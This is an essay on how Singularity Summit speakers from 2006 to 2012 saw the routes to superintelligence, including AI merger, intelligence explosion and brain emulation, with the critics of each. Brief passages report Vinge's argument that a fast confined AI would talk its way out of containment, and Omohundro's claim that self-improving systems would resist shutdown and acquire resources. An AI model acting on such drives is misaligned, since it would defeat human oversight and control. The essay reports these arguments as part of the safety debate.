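# What Speakers at the Singularity Summits (2006–2012) Said About the Route to Superintelligence

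## The summits, their record, and the routes under discussion

The Singularity Summits were seven yearly conferences about superintelligence and the "singularity". A superintelligence is a mind that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field, and the singularity is the transition that many speakers expected when such minds appear. The summits ran from 2006 to 2012 in the San Francisco Bay Area and New York. Speakers included AI researchers, neuroscientists, inventors, investors, science-fiction writers and a few outspoken critics. Some expected engineers to build superintelligence, others expected people to gradually become superintelligent, and some thought the whole subject premature.

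The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a research and advocacy group founded in 2000, was the organisation most closely tied to the series. It became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013.

### Who ran the summits

MIRI's *Singularity Summit* page names three founders of the conference: the institute itself, the inventor and author Ray Kurzweil, and the investor Peter Thiel. Tyler Emerson, the institute's executive director in 2006, gave a different account at the time. After a life-extension website described the institute as the principal driving force behind the first summit, Emerson sent a correction, which appears in Fight Aging!'s *The Singularity Summit at Stanford, May 13th*. Emerson called the description "partially accurate" but wrote that the summit was a Stanford event, which the university's Symbolic Systems Program had organised and the institute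 had only co-sponsored.

The press release supports Emerson. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a research fellow at the institute who would speak at five of the seven summits, forwarded it to a mailing list a month before the event (Yudkowsky, 2006, *Singularity Summit at Stanford, 5/13*). It lists the Symbolic Systems Program as host, and its co-sponsors include the institute, Kurzweil's website KurzweilAI.net and Thiel's hedge fund, Clarium Capital. All three of the later "founders" therefore had a hand in sponsoring the first summit, and the two accounts differ mainly over Stanford's part. Emerson's account is stronger because it dates from 2006, but a small institute seeking academic standing also had something to gain from putting Stanford's name first.

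That first summit was a free one-day event in Stanford Memorial Auditorium on 13 May 2006. The 2007 summit was also in the Bay Area. The third was on 25 October 2008 at the Montgomery Theater in San Jose, according to an attendee's blog post, *The singularity will go mainstream* (2008). The summits then alternated between New York (2009 and 2011) and the Bay Area (2010 and 2012). By 2009 the series had become a sizeable commercial conference. In *Machine Intelligence* (2009), a report for Forbes, Myers counted more than 800 people at the 92nd Street Y, with weekend tickets at $498.

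Soon after the 2012 meeting, the institute sold the summit to Singularity University, a training organisation for business and government leaders that Kurzweil had co-founded. In its announcement of 6 December, Singularity University (2012) described plans for an expanded conference covering energy, medicine and entrepreneurship as well as AI. It also bought the institute's brand and web domain, so the institute needed a new name. In its *December 2012 Newsletter*, the Singularity Institute (2012) allocated most of the proceeds to a fund for a "Friendly AI team", researchers who would work on making advanced AI safe, and told supporters that its years of movement-building had succeeded well enough for it to turn to research. The new name followed on 30 January 2013, when MIRI (2013) described its future as "a singular focus on research".

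Both parties had said that the institute would co-produce the summit in some later years, but MIRI's list of talks stops at 2012, and the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* also dates the series to 2006–2012.

### The routes

Luke Muehlhauser, who ran the institute at the time of the sale, said in the announcement that the meaning of "singularity" had broadened since 2000, though it had never been very narrow. Kurzweil defined it in the 2006 press release as a period of technological change so rapid and deep that it irreversibly transforms human life. Yudkowsky told the 2007 audience that the word covered three separate schools of thought. Treder (2009) reported in *Singing the Singularity* that the organisers of the 2009 summit preferred the image of an "event horizon".

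The sense of "singularity" most relevant to the question of routes comes from Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer at San Diego State University. In an essay for a NASA symposium, Vinge (1993) tied the singularity to one cause, the technological creation of greater-than-human intelligence, and named four ways this might happen.

The most familiar route is to build a computer that is "awake" and superhumanly intelligent. People design or train this AI from scratch rather than copying a particular brain. A common milestone on this route is artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do the whole range of intellectual tasks that people can. Vinge took the next step of the argument from the statistician I. J. Good, who set it out in 1965. Designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that surpassed people at all intellectual work would design better machines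 than people can, and those machines would design still better ones. Good called this feedback loop an "intelligence explosion".

Vinge's second possibility was that a large computer network might "wake up" together with its users. By 2012 he was calling a version of this "humans plus the internet", a collective intelligence made of many people, networks, databases and software.

The other two routes start from the individual person. Interfaces between people and computers might become so close that the user counts as superhumanly intelligent, or people might find biological ways to improve the human intellect directly. Approaches that use computers or biology to raise human ability, with the human staying at the centre, are generally called intelligence amplification, though Vinge also applied the term to networks. The closest kind of interface is the brain–computer interface, which carries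 signals directly between a brain and a computer. Vinge thought that a link of 100 bits per second would already help stroke patients, and that tapping the optic nerve might yield a million bits per second, but only with detailed knowledge of how vision is wired and an enormous web of precisely placed electrodes.

Kurzweil favours the merger route, which takes amplification further by gradually joining human brains with machine intelligence until nobody can separate the two. He has long held this view, and in the publisher's summary of his 2024 book, "singularity" means the direct connection of brains with AI by 2045.

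Vinge's four routes leave out whole brain emulation, or uploading, which took up a good deal of time at the summits. It means scanning a particular brain and running a model of it that behaves as the original did. The roboticist Rodney Brooks included it when he summarised Kurzweil's options in IEEE Spectrum's *The Singularity* (2008), a special report by the engineering magazine. Vinge, who contributed to the same report, had by then added a fifth route, but it was "Digital Gaia", a world of embedded microprocessors that becomes a superhuman being in its own right. Emulation also appealed to some people for a reason that has no bearing on how soon it might arrive. In IEEE Spectrum's *Waiting for the Rapture*, the magazine's Glenn Zorpette wrote of enthusiasts who hoped to upload their consciousness and so never face death.

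### Possible, first, desirable

Speakers often treated three questions as one: which routes to superintelligence are possible, which will get there first, and which we should want. Vinge's essay helps distinguish them because his answer differs from one question to the next.

Vinge expected greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, but he named conditions under which he would be wrong. He said he would be surprised to see it before 2005 or after 2030, a window that Vinge (2010) reaffirmed. The forecast relied on the steady improvement of computer hardware, so it depended on how much computing a brain does. Vinge reported that most participants at a 1992 workshop on thinking machines expected hardware as powerful as the brain in ten to forty years. A minority suspected that single neurons compute far more than the usual estimates assume, in which case the machines of the day could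 fall short of the brain by a factor of ten billion. Vinge wrote that if the minority was right, we might never see a singularity. Hardware progress would level off in the early 2000s because nobody could automate the design work, leaving very powerful computers that never "wake up".

Vinge leaned toward amplified human intelligence arriving before AI built from scratch. Amplification looked much easier to him because in humans "the hardest development problems have already been solved", and it is simpler to build on a working mind than to find out what a mind is and then construct one. Of the amplification projects in the essay, he thought the internet was moving fastest and might bring on the singularity before anything else.

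Vinge had hoped that amplifying human intelligence, the easier route, would also be the safer one, but he admitted that he was disappointed. Amplifying individuals could create "a rather sinister elite", and humans carry millions of years of evolved competitiveness that an artificial mind need not share. A creature built from nothing might therefore prove more benign than one "with a kernel based on fang and talon". But Vinge also doubted that people could safely confine a fast artificial mind. He compared it to a person locked in a house by jailers who think a million times more slowly. The prisoner, with years of subjective time to think, would surely hit on some "helpful advice" that led to escape. He doubted built-in rules too, because rules strict enough to work would make a machine less able than its unrestricted rivals, and competition would favour the rivals.

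Some people expect machines to surpass human intelligence but reject the idea of an intelligence explosion. Jeff Hawkins is one example. He founded the handheld-computer company Palm and later Numenta, which builds software based on a theory of the human neocortex. Accounts of the summits sometimes name him as a speaker, but MIRI's list of talks does not include him. They may be confusing him with Dileep George, who spoke in 2011 and is listed as a Numenta co-founder in STVP's *Jeff Hawkins* profile. Hawkins told IEEE Spectrum in 2008 that he expected people to build machines more intelligent than humans, perhaps quickly, but that an intelligence explosion "will never happen". He argued that intelligence depends largely on experience and training, which a better design does not supply by itself, and that exponential growth of any kind runs into limits because it uses up matter, energy and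 time exponentially.

In a 2005 book, Kurzweil drew a conclusion about safety from a forecast about the route. He argued that AI will be "intimately embedded in our bodies and brains" and so "will reflect our values because it will be us". Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, quoted the passage in May 2006 and objected that the values of some humans have caused a great deal of misery to others. The merger could happen as Kurzweil predicted and still produce a society that most people would not choose. This objection is close to Vinge's worry about elites, and it seems right, because Kurzweil's argument needs a further premise about whose values get amplified.

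### Who spoke

Three days before the first summit, Hibbard (2006) objected to the choice of speakers in *the Singularity Summit and regulation of AI*, mainly because none seemed likely to call for government regulation of intelligent machines. The writer Bill McKibben wanted to prohibit the new technologies outright, and Yudkowsky, as Hibbard read him, had only contempt for regulation. Hibbard took a position between these two, wanting regulation backed by a public movement like environmentalism, and treaties on intelligent weapons like those on nuclear ones. (Vinge had argued in 1993 that laws against such machines would only ensure that somebody else got them first.) Hibbard asked why the sociologist James Hughes, the obvious person to argue for regulation, was not on the programme.

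Hughes spoke the following year. Hibbard became a research associate of the institute in 2012, after winning its $1,000 prize for a paper on avoiding unintended behaviour in AI. So the organisers did not shut out their critics, and the 2006 programme had already included McKibben and the sceptical cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. The complaint still identifies a real limit on the summits as evidence. The organisers chose speakers to make an interesting weekend, not to represent a profession, so the number of speakers who favoured each route is not a measure of expert opinion.

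Counting the talks would be awkward anyway, because Kurzweil appeared at all seven summits and his view would be counted many times. Many speakers didn't discuss the route to superintelligence at all, and talked about personal genomics or the history of Bayes' theorem. The psychologist Steven Pinker, who told IEEE Spectrum in 2008 that there was "not the slightest reason to believe in a coming singularity", spoke at the 2012 summit about the decline of violence.

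### What survives

MIRI's page lists 148 talks, panels and other items and links transcripts for 51 of them, very unevenly spread.

| Summit | Items listed | With a transcript |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 15 | 1 |
| 2007 | 25 | 20 |
| 2008 | 15 | 0 |
| 2009 | 31 | 5 |
| 2010 | 21 | 3 |
| 2011 | 24 | 6 |
| 2012 | 17 | 16 |

The page has one transcript from 2006, Yudkowsky's, and only audio for that year's other items. Most items from later years that lack a transcript also have audio recordings.

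Volunteers did much of the transcribing, and they produced more transcripts than MIRI's page shows. In the comments under the online *Comprehensive List of All Singularity Summit Talks and Video Links*, one volunteer reported transcribing four talks from 2008, including Vinge's conversation with the journalist Bob Pisani, and another reported transcribing six from 2009. MIRI links no text for any of these ten talks. A third volunteer reported rewording Nick Bostrom's 2006 talk and cutting it to about a third of its length, so a text that circulates as a transcript may be a condensation. Listeners also typed notes on some of the 2009 talks, which can establish what a speaker argued but are a poor source for quotations.

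These gaps affect some routes more than others. Nearly all of the 2007 summit, which dealt mostly with AI built from scratch, is available as text. MIRI's page has only audio for three talks on whole brain emulation, by Dharmendra Modha of IBM in 2008 and by Anders Sandberg and Randal Koene in 2009, so their arguments are harder to check word for word.

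## 2006 to 2008: merging with machines, self-improving AI, and the doubters

### Kurzweil's curves

Kurzweil called his keynote at the first summit "The Singularity: a hard or soft takeoff?" A takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level machines to superintelligence. Vinge's *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005* (2005) defines a soft takeoff as one that lasts years, and people may still disagree afterwards about when it began and ended. A hard takeoff is much faster. Vinge gave Kurzweil's 2005 book as his example of a soft takeoff. The written accounts of the keynote come from attendees and the press.

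One attendee, writing for Daily Kos, broke the argument into three trends. Within about twenty years, scanners would become good enough to show how the brain works. Chips would keep improving in line with Moore's law, with the number of transistors doubling about every two years. AI theory and software would also advance. Together, these trends would produce a computer that thinks as well as a person, but more than a billion times faster.

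Kurzweil's own rate was steeper than Moore's law. He told ACM Ubiquity in 2006 that information technology doubles its power every year, and he predicted a billionfold increase in 25 years. Yearly doubling would multiply power by only about 34 million in that time. A billionfold increase takes thirty doublings, or one every ten months. Kurzweil believed that the doubling time was shrinking, which could make up the difference. Still, over 25 years, a two-month difference in the doubling time changes the result about thirtyfold, so these forecasts are less exact than they look.

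Kurzweil answered people who found his dates too early by citing the Human Genome Project. According to an attendee's account on Daily Kos, he said the project was 1% finished halfway through its planned fifteen years and completed the other 99% in the next five. The attendee warned that the numbers might be slightly off, but the logic is sound, since seven doublings take 1% past 100%. Kurzweil (2006) wrote in *The near-term inevitability of radical life extension and expansion* that the amount of genetic data sequenced had doubled every year while the cost fell by half. But biologists could measure their progress because they knew roughly how long the genome was and how to read it, whereas nobody can say what percentage of the mind we understand.

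The curves therefore don't show how to get from hardware to a mind, since a computer as powerful as a brain still needs a program that thinks. According to the live notes in Orban (2007), *Liveblogging the Singularity Summit 2007*, Yudkowsky told the second summit that a billion operations per second, a modest amount even then, might be enough for an intelligence explosion, but that writing the code would take another hundred years' worth of science. Wendell Wallach of Yale asked the same audience whether models made only of neurons and synapses leave out work done by other parts of the brain, such as glial cells.

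In *How Neuronanotechnology Will Lead to Melding of Mind and Machine*, Kurzweil (2007) argued that the brain gets easier to model at higher levels, because whole regions such as the cerebellum, though not simple, are simpler than a single neuron. This is a good reply to Wallach's worry about missing detail, because engineers often model a system without modelling the physics of its parts. But the approach helps only once somebody knows what a region does, a problem Kurzweil returned to in his 2010 talk on how to build a mind.

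In the press release that Yudkowsky forwarded in 2006, Kurzweil predicted that by 2029 computers would pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation, and that by the 2040s civilisation would be "billions of times more intelligent". CNN Money's *Readying a radical business plan* (2006) reported that he expected people to upload their brains shortly after the 2020s. The science writer Ronald Bailey, who heard him speak by video link the following year, reported in *Will Super Smart Artificial Intelligences Keep Humans Around As Pets?* (2007) that Kurzweil expected a $1,000 laptop to be powerful enough within fifteen years to simulate a brain, and AI to exist before 2030. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Ray Kurzweil* (2022), he still gave 2029 as the date for the Turing test.

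These dates would fit AI built from scratch equally well, but Kurzweil forecast a merger because he believed people would put the machines inside themselves. In *Reinventing humanity*, Kurzweil (2006) wrote that "we will combine our brain power" with that of computers. Bailey understood him to mean that people would augment themselves until they essentially became superintelligent AIs. If the electronic part of a mind runs a billion times faster than the neurons, as Kurzweil's numbers imply, it will soon do nearly all of the thinking, and the merged person will differ from an AI mainly in having once been human.

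### Hofstadter's cartoons

Douglas Hofstadter, who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, replied to Kurzweil at the 2006 summit in a talk called "Trying to muse rationally about the Singularity scenario". The organisers had asked him how likely it was that a network of "superminds" would eclipse or absorb humanity within a few decades. According to the blog post *Short Attention Span Theater*, he used original cartoons to attack Kurzweil's prediction that people would upload human intelligence to computers.

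Hofstadter's cartoons reflected his doubt about the dates. He pointed out that growth that looks exponential often turns out to be an S-curve, steep in the middle and flat at the end. According to a summary of the talk in *Ribo, Ribit, Robot, Rabbit, Reboot*, he also thought the short timescales and the promises of immortality made the futurists less credible.

But the same summary says Hofstadter worried that mainstream science was neither taking the core ideas seriously nor finding serious arguments against them. *Is the singularity near?*, written by an attendee, calls this appeal for more rigorous discussion his best point. It also rates Kurzweil as possibly the most rigorous speaker apart from the roboticist Sebastian Thrun, but does not find much "science" in Kurzweil's ideas.

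Hofstadter had a personal stake in the answer. In remarks quoted in *Hofstadter on AI*, he said he would have been "extremely upset" if AI had come close to human intelligence in thirty years, because he would have feared "that our minds and souls were not deep". That fear is a reason to hope the forecasts are wrong, but it isn't evidence against them.

By 2023 Hofstadter had changed his mind. In a podcast interview that June, he said he had always accepted that computers could rival human intelligence in principle, but had expected it to take hundreds of years. Programs that won at chess and Go, then translation systems, then large language models had undermined that expectation. He thought GPT-4 still made too many mistakes to count as more intelligent than people, but that its successors might surpass us "very soon", which could mean five years or twenty. He called the prospect terrifying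 and said he thought about it practically every day. He was also surprised that so much apparent thinking could come from a network whose signals travel in only one direction.

Hofstadter's reversal supports Kurzweil's timing much more than his route. The systems that changed Hofstadter's mind were AI that engineers built from scratch and trained on data, and the uploading he mocked in 2006 still hasn't happened.

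### The intelligence explosion

Yudkowsky's argument did not depend on smooth curves or a merger with machines. He began his 2006 talk by observing that we usually measure intelligence by comparing humans with one another, from the slow to the brilliant. In a passage that Barry (2007) quotes in *The Explosion of Intelligence*, he compared humans with mice and lizards instead. On that scale all humans are close together, and the short distance between us and other animals has been enough to transform the planet.

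Yudkowsky next applied Good's feedback loop to any technology that raises intelligence, not only to AI, because intelligence produces technology. In a short spoken introduction from 2007, his first example was a brain–computer interface whose users design a better interface, and his "purest case" was an AI that rewrites its own source code. Speed would add to the effect. Bailey reported Yudkowsky's calculation that a mind running a million times faster than a brain would do a year's thinking every 31 seconds.

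Yudkowsky claimed in the spoken introduction that if you can improve intelligence "even a little, the process accelerates". That is too strong, and his written account of the same year is more careful. It compares the process to a nuclear chain reaction, in which each improvement must trigger, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size (Yudkowsky 2007). If each improvement leads to *k* more and *k* is 0.5, the process dies out after a total of two improvements, counting the first. If *k* is 0.9, the total is ten. The total grows without limit only if *k* is at least 1, and even then only until physics or something else intervenes.

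Nobody at the summits had a way to measure *k*. Hawkins's objection that intelligence comes largely from training and experience amounts to a claim that *k* is low. Yudkowsky later identified the "returns on cognitive reinvestment" as the key issue in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* and noted that very little formal work existed on it.

By Yudkowsky's later account, Hofstadter objected to his diagram of intelligence, which placed the "village idiot" right next to Einstein, and said that Einstein should be far off to the right. Their disagreement affects how much warning people would get. If Yudkowsky's diagram is right, an AI that reaches the level of an ordinary person is almost at the level of a genius and may pass both quickly. Hofstadter's view implies a long stretch between the two levels, during which people could see what was coming.

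At the 2007 summit, Yudkowsky distinguished his thesis from two others also called the singularity. Each of the three schools he described has a modest core claim and a strong version.

| School | Core claim | Strong claim | Advocates he named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change is coming | Progress follows smooth curves, so we can date future inventions fairly precisely | Kurzweil, John Smart, perhaps Alvin Toffler |
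| Event horizon | Minds smarter than ours will make the future different in kind | Nobody less intelligent can predict what such minds will do | Vinge |
| Intelligence explosion | Smarter minds can build still smarter minds | The feedback runs quickly to superintelligence | Good, Yudkowsky |

The core claims support one another, but Yudkowsky argued that the strong claims tend to conflict. Extending Moore's law past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to describe 2099 means predicting the behaviour of minds that the event-horizon school calls unpredictable. It also assumes that progress will continue at the same pace after much faster thinkers take over the research. Both objections apply to Kurzweil's forecast for the 2040s, which are more than a decade after he expected a machine to pass the Turing test.

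The schools classify claims about the singularity and do not correspond to particular routes to superintelligence. The event horizon school includes both brain–computer interfaces and AI, and Yudkowsky's written example of an intelligence explosion uses brain–computer interfaces. An accelerationist could consistently expect either AI built from scratch or a merger with machines.

Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist whose company was working on self-improving AI, argued at the 2007 summit that self-improving systems of any design would converge on the "rational economic agent" of the textbooks, which has consistent preferences and picks whatever action best satisfies them on average. Omohundro (2007), *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*, gives the example of an agent that prefers San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco, and Palo Alto to Berkeley. This agent will drive in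 circles, burning fuel and gaining nothing. A system that can change itself has a reason to remove such flaws.

Such an agent would have four drives whatever its final goal: to use resources efficiently, to preserve itself, to acquire more resources, and to find creative new ways of reaching its goal. A chess program would resist being switched off because it can't win games while it is off, and it might seek a spaceship because most of the universe's matter and energy is in space. Omohundro accepted that designers could give a system goals that override the drives, though this would somewhat reduce its performance. The argument also assumes that a system already has fairly stable goals and can rewrite itself, which is a strong assumption about early AI. Still, it implies that competition for resources could arise without evolution, which makes AI built from scratch look more dangerous than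 Vinge had suggested when he hoped that a mind without our evolutionary past might be more benign.

### Raising an AI in Second Life

Many of the AI researchers at the 2007 summit hoped to raise a mind like a child, Bailey found, and few wanted to specify one line by line. Sam Adams of IBM described Joshua Blue, a project that aimed to match the abilities of a three-year-old. He argued that a young mind learns by forming "superstitions", or false patterns, and then forgetting most of them.

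Ben Goertzel, who ran the AI company Novamente, had the most public version of this plan. He wanted to put self-improving agents into virtual worlds such as Second Life, where people meet through animated figures. The agents would be babies or pets with simulated bodies and senses, and other users would play with and teach them. The New Atlantis (2009), in a live report of his talk that year, describes the design behind the pets. Goertzel distinguished several kinds of memory, including memory for skills, events and facts. He wanted to join them in one knowledge base where each kind would support the others, an effect he called "cognitive synergy".

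Goertzel made three forecasts of a positive singularity, all pointing to 2016. He gave a talk elsewhere in 2006 called "Ten Years to a Positive Singularity", and his talk at the 2007 summit was titled "Nine Years to a Positive Singularity – If We Really, Really Try". In 2009 he said that seven years were left. The New Atlantis reported the same condition, that it would take ten years only if we really tried.

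No AGI existed in 2016. The best-known AI success that year came when Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, and AlphaGo could only play Go. Goertzel can reply that the world didn't really try. That condition protects the forecast from refutation, but listeners could learn very little from the date unless they knew how much effort would count as trying. The 2009 talk ended with a request for money and C++ programmers. When the money arrived, most of it went to a different method. The language models that brought AI much closer to general ability learned mainly from huge collections of text, without a virtual childhood.

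Peter Voss, the founder of the company Adaptive A.I., was bolder. He told the 2007 audience that AI would almost certainly arrive within ten years, and probably within five. When Itamar Arel argued in 2009 that AGI might be about ten years away, the audience was more cautious, and most disagreed with him in a show of hands, according to an attendee's report in Discover.

Barney Pell, who ran the search company Powerset, made a more accurate forecast at the 2007 summit. He said that AGI research was short of funding as well as difficult, and predicted that better AI would at some point become central to better products, whose revenue would pay for better AI. This feedback loop depends on customers rather than on AI rewriting its own source code, and it describes the industry's later growth quite well.

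### Brooks and Norvig on gradual change

Rodney Brooks, who opened the 2007 summit with a talk called "The Singularity: A Period Not An Event", was sceptical about the word "singularity" but not about AGI. In *The Panasonic Professor*, Goatchurch (2007) quotes him as saying that Hollywood films take today's world and add one new thing, but by the time an AGI appears, the world will already have changed, and so will we. "Notice I said 'when', not 'if'", he added. He allowed for one exception, joking that observers near the star Tau Ceti might be laughing at us as chipmunks too dim to build one.

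Brooks sketched several ways this could happen, including household robots that look after people and brain implants developed from the cochlear implants already in use. By then, according to a news report reposted in *I think I saw this movie* (2007), "who is us and who is them" would be a different question. This view is close to Kurzweil's idea of a merger with machines. But Brooks rejected the idea of a sharp break, and with it the idea that people today can plan for a superintelligence arriving in a world otherwise like their own.

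He was also willing to use exponential curves. In *[Exclusive] Rodney Brooks Keynote at Singularity Summit*, Lamis (2007) reported that Brooks compared a robot cart that covered 20 metres in six hours in 1978 with Stanley, the Stanford car that won a desert race in 2005 after driving for about as long. Brooks concluded that the distance had doubled every two years. Orban's notes give the cart only 2 metres, but Lamis's figure fits that rate better, because going from 20 metres to the race's 132 miles takes between thirteen and fourteen doublings in 27 years.

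Brooks's other curve was less accurate. He estimated that $400 would buy an iPod with 10 gigabytes in 2003 and twice as much each year after that, which comes to about 10,000 gigabytes in 2013. The largest iPod on sale in 2013 held 160 gigabytes. People had begun to stream their music, and there was little reason to build a much larger one. Thrun, who led the Stanford team that built Stanley, also extrapolated too far from early success. CNN Money reported that he predicted at the 2006 summit that robots would drive reliably in cities by 2010. Driverless taxis opened to the public in a few places around 2020. Both cases support Hofstadter's warning about S-curves, and the second also shows how long the last part of a task can take after rapid early progress.

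Peter Norvig, then Google's director of research, doubted that acceleration was general. Bailey reported his figures, which showed that world GDP had grown by a steady 1.6% a year over the past century and that life expectancy wasn't accelerating either. Kurzweil replied that his forecasts were mainly about information technology, and that GDP misses improvements in quality. Bailey noted that an Apple II cost about $7,800 in 2007 dollars, while a far better iMac cost $1,149. The point about quality is fair, but the reply also narrows Kurzweil's claim. A singularity that transforms human life has to reach beyond computers, and Norvig's figures showed no sign of that.

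*Google and Continuous Improvement* describes how Norvig also looked for breakthroughs by searching the academic literature from 1968 onwards for papers that contained both "AI" and "unlike previous". Claims of novelty appeared at much the same rate throughout, and he took this as a sign that nothing major was close. The test is weak because it measures how researchers advertise their work, and they would probably write "unlike previous" in any decade.

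Norvig said AGI would need, among other things, a form of logic that handles probabilities, problem-solving at several levels of detail, and efficient learning from "lots of data". The last became central to modern AI, but later language models worked without an explicit system of logic. Norvig, like Brooks, expected people to recognise the singularity only by looking back over a long period of steady improvement.

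### Horgan, and Kurzweil's answer to his critics

The 2008 programme covered robots, collective intelligence and brain simulation, and its speakers included Vinge, Nova Spivack and Dharmendra Modha. Kurzweil also appeared on stage with a determined opponent, the science journalist John Horgan. MIRI lists Glenn Zorpette as the third participant and links only to audio. Horgan had just written an essay on consciousness for IEEE's special report on the singularity. In it, he argued that neuroscientists still did not know the neural code, the rules by which electrical activity in the brain becomes perception, memory and thought, and that the singularity was closer to a religious vision than a scientific one.

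The argument about the neural code is a serious objection to uploading and to any merger that depends on reading and writing thoughts, but it does not apply to AI built from scratch, which can work by different rules. Horgan sometimes confused these positions. He admitted in Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins* that his 2008 interview with Yudkowsky went badly because he had assumed Yudkowsky was a disciple of Kurzweil.

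Kurzweil devoted a talk to his critics at the 2009 summit. According to the live report by The New Atlantis (2009), he listed things computers now did that people had once said they never could. He added that once we understand how a machine does something, we stop being impressed by it. He argued that giving up dangerous technologies, as some wanted, would sacrifice their benefits, require a totalitarian government to enforce it, and drive the research underground. He also said that the best way to give future AI good values was to have good values now.

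The reporter complained that Kurzweil had picked the easiest objections and had not answered the smartest critics. That seems right. Kurzweil's list refutes people who say machines will never reach human intelligence, but Hofstadter, Brooks and Norvig all accepted that they might, and disputed how fast or in what way it would happen. His advice on values also assumes that AI will pick up whatever values we have, which Omohundro's argument gives a reason to doubt.

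Responding to other speakers at the same summit, Kurzweil said he did not think that the brain relies on quantum effects, or that a machine would need quantum computing to pass the Turing test, as The New Atlantis (2009) reported. His estimates of when computers would match the brain depended on his being right about this. He seems to have been right about the Turing test, at least, since the language models that unsettled Hofstadter run on conventional chips.

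## 2009 to 2011: copying the brain, connecting to it, or borrowing its methods

On the first morning of the 2009 summit, speakers discussed two routes to superintelligence. Anna Salamon of the Singularity Institute opened with a talk on AI that improves itself, and then Anders Sandberg and Randal Koene argued for whole brain emulation. Later that day, and at the next two summits, other speakers proposed connecting devices to the brain, or learning how it solves problems without copying it.

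### Sandberg's roadmap

Dharmendra Modha of IBM had spoken about large brain simulations in 2008. His group simulated huge numbers of simplified neurons and wired them using general statistics about the cortex rather than a scan of any one animal. In November 2009 IBM announced a simulation on the scale of a cat's cortex, though a simulation of that size need not do anything a cat does. Henry Markram, who led the rival Blue Brain project in Switzerland, called IBM's claim a hoax.

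Sandberg, of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, wanted a model of one particular brain. His argument survives in a rough transcript that a listener typed as he spoke, so its wording is unreliable. He argued that engineers emulating a brain would need to know how ion channels and synapses behave, but not what memory or consciousness is. So he also treated emulation as a time limit for other AI research, because even if nobody manages to build a mind from scratch, people copying brains will eventually produce one.

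The work starts with a scan. According to notes that another attendee posted to a discussion group, the consensus minimum resolution was 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres, fine enough to follow the thinnest branches of a neuron. A human brain fills about 1.4 litres, so a scan at that resolution would have roughly 10²¹ points and, at one byte per point, take up a billion terabytes. Sandberg said that existing microscopes already had fine enough resolution but could cover only tiny volumes. His favourite machine, at Texas A&M University, shaved tissue with a knife and photographed it as it cut. The science writer Carl Zimmer, who attended as a sceptic, put the machine's resolution at 160 nanometres in *Can You Live Forever?* (2010), which is about thirty times too coarse in two of the three directions.

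Next, software has to turn the images into a working model. It must trace each neuron's branches through dense tissue and work out which connections excite a neuron and which inhibit it. Sandberg admitted that this would take a lot of development, and joked that graduate students could do it by hand because they are cheap. He mentioned that array tomography also records some of the tissue's chemistry. This step looks like the weakest part of the roadmap, because a scan shows the structure of dead tissue, and building the model requires information about how that tissue behaved when it was alive.

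The last step is to run the model. Mikael Djurfeldt and colleagues in Sweden held the record in 2009, with a simulation of 22 million neurons and 11 billion synapses. A human brain has about 4,500 times as many neurons. According to the attendee's notes, a realistic human simulation would need 100 teraflops, or 100 trillion calculations a second. The fastest supercomputer of 2009 was more than ten times faster than that, so the attendee may have misheard, or Sandberg may have meant a very simple model.

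The computing power needed to emulate a brain depends on how much detail matters. Sandberg hoped to limit that detail through what he called scale separation. Physicists can predict the pressure of a gas without tracking its molecules, because the molecular motions average out. If the brain has a similar break between levels, an emulation can ignore everything below it. Sandberg was optimistic that it does but called this an open scientific question. Wendell Wallach had worried in 2007 about models that leave out glial cells, but Sandberg said glia turn out to take fairly little computing power to simulate.

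According to Ronald Bailey's report, condensed in Andy Ross's collection *Singularity Summit 2009*, Sandberg thought emulation was only 20 years away. Zimmer heard "a few decades". Sandberg was less sure that an emulation would have a mind. Zimmer reported that Sandberg thought it "pretty likely" that a complete simulation would produce one, but said he had no evidence and wanted to test it.

### Koene's argument, and the neuroscientists'

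Koene, a neuroscientist at the technology firm Fatronik-Tecnalia, argued that people need emulation whether or not it is the quickest way to a smarter machine. The fullest account of his talk is an unsympathetic live report in The New Atlantis. Koene began with the threat of human extinction and the suffering that comes with ageing and death. He said that medicine that slows ageing would leave people just as exposed to accidents and just as limited intellectually, and he compared treating the body's failures one at a time to a game of whack-a-mole. He concluded that the only real solution was to stop depending on a single "substrate", the biological brain, and to keep copies of the mind's information in several places.

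This is a reason to want emulation, but not to expect it soon. It also assumes that a backup of a person is that person, an assumption questioners pressed him on. Razib Khan, who reviewed the talks for Discover, was not convinced that emulation deserved priority over piecemeal improvements to thinking.

Koene also suggested a nearer-term use for emulations, which was to test treatments and brain implants on them before risking them on patients. An audience member asked whether emulated people shouldn't have the same right as anyone else to refuse experiments. Koene said he saw no reason they shouldn't, and the audience applauded. He pointed out that experimenters could undo any damage to an emulation, but that doesn't settle the matter, because the emulation would still have gone through the experiment.

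After the summit Zimmer called Olaf Sporns, a neuroscientist at Indiana University, to ask about uploading. "This is not going to happen," Sporns said. His group had mapped the long fibres between 1,000 regions of the human brain and built a model in which each region sent signals along them. At rest, the model produced slow waves like those of a real resting brain. Sporns expected such models to improve, but found it ridiculous to think they would capture an individual's mind. He thought they were valuable because they could reveal the laws that govern thinking networks, much as aerodynamics helps people build aeroplanes. He did expect robots with humanlike cognition, which he said were "going to happen."

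Events since then fit Sporns's view better than Sandberg's date. In 2024 the FlyWire consortium completed the wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, with about 140,000 neurons, and a simple simulation based on it correctly predicted which neurons trigger feeding. In April 2025 the MICrONS project published a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, with about half a billion synapses. The team imaged it at roughly 4 by 4 by 40 nanometres, slightly finer than Sandberg had asked for, so he was right about the resolution. But a human brain is about 1.4 million times larger than that sample, and his twenty years end in 2029.

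### Would a copied brain become superintelligent?

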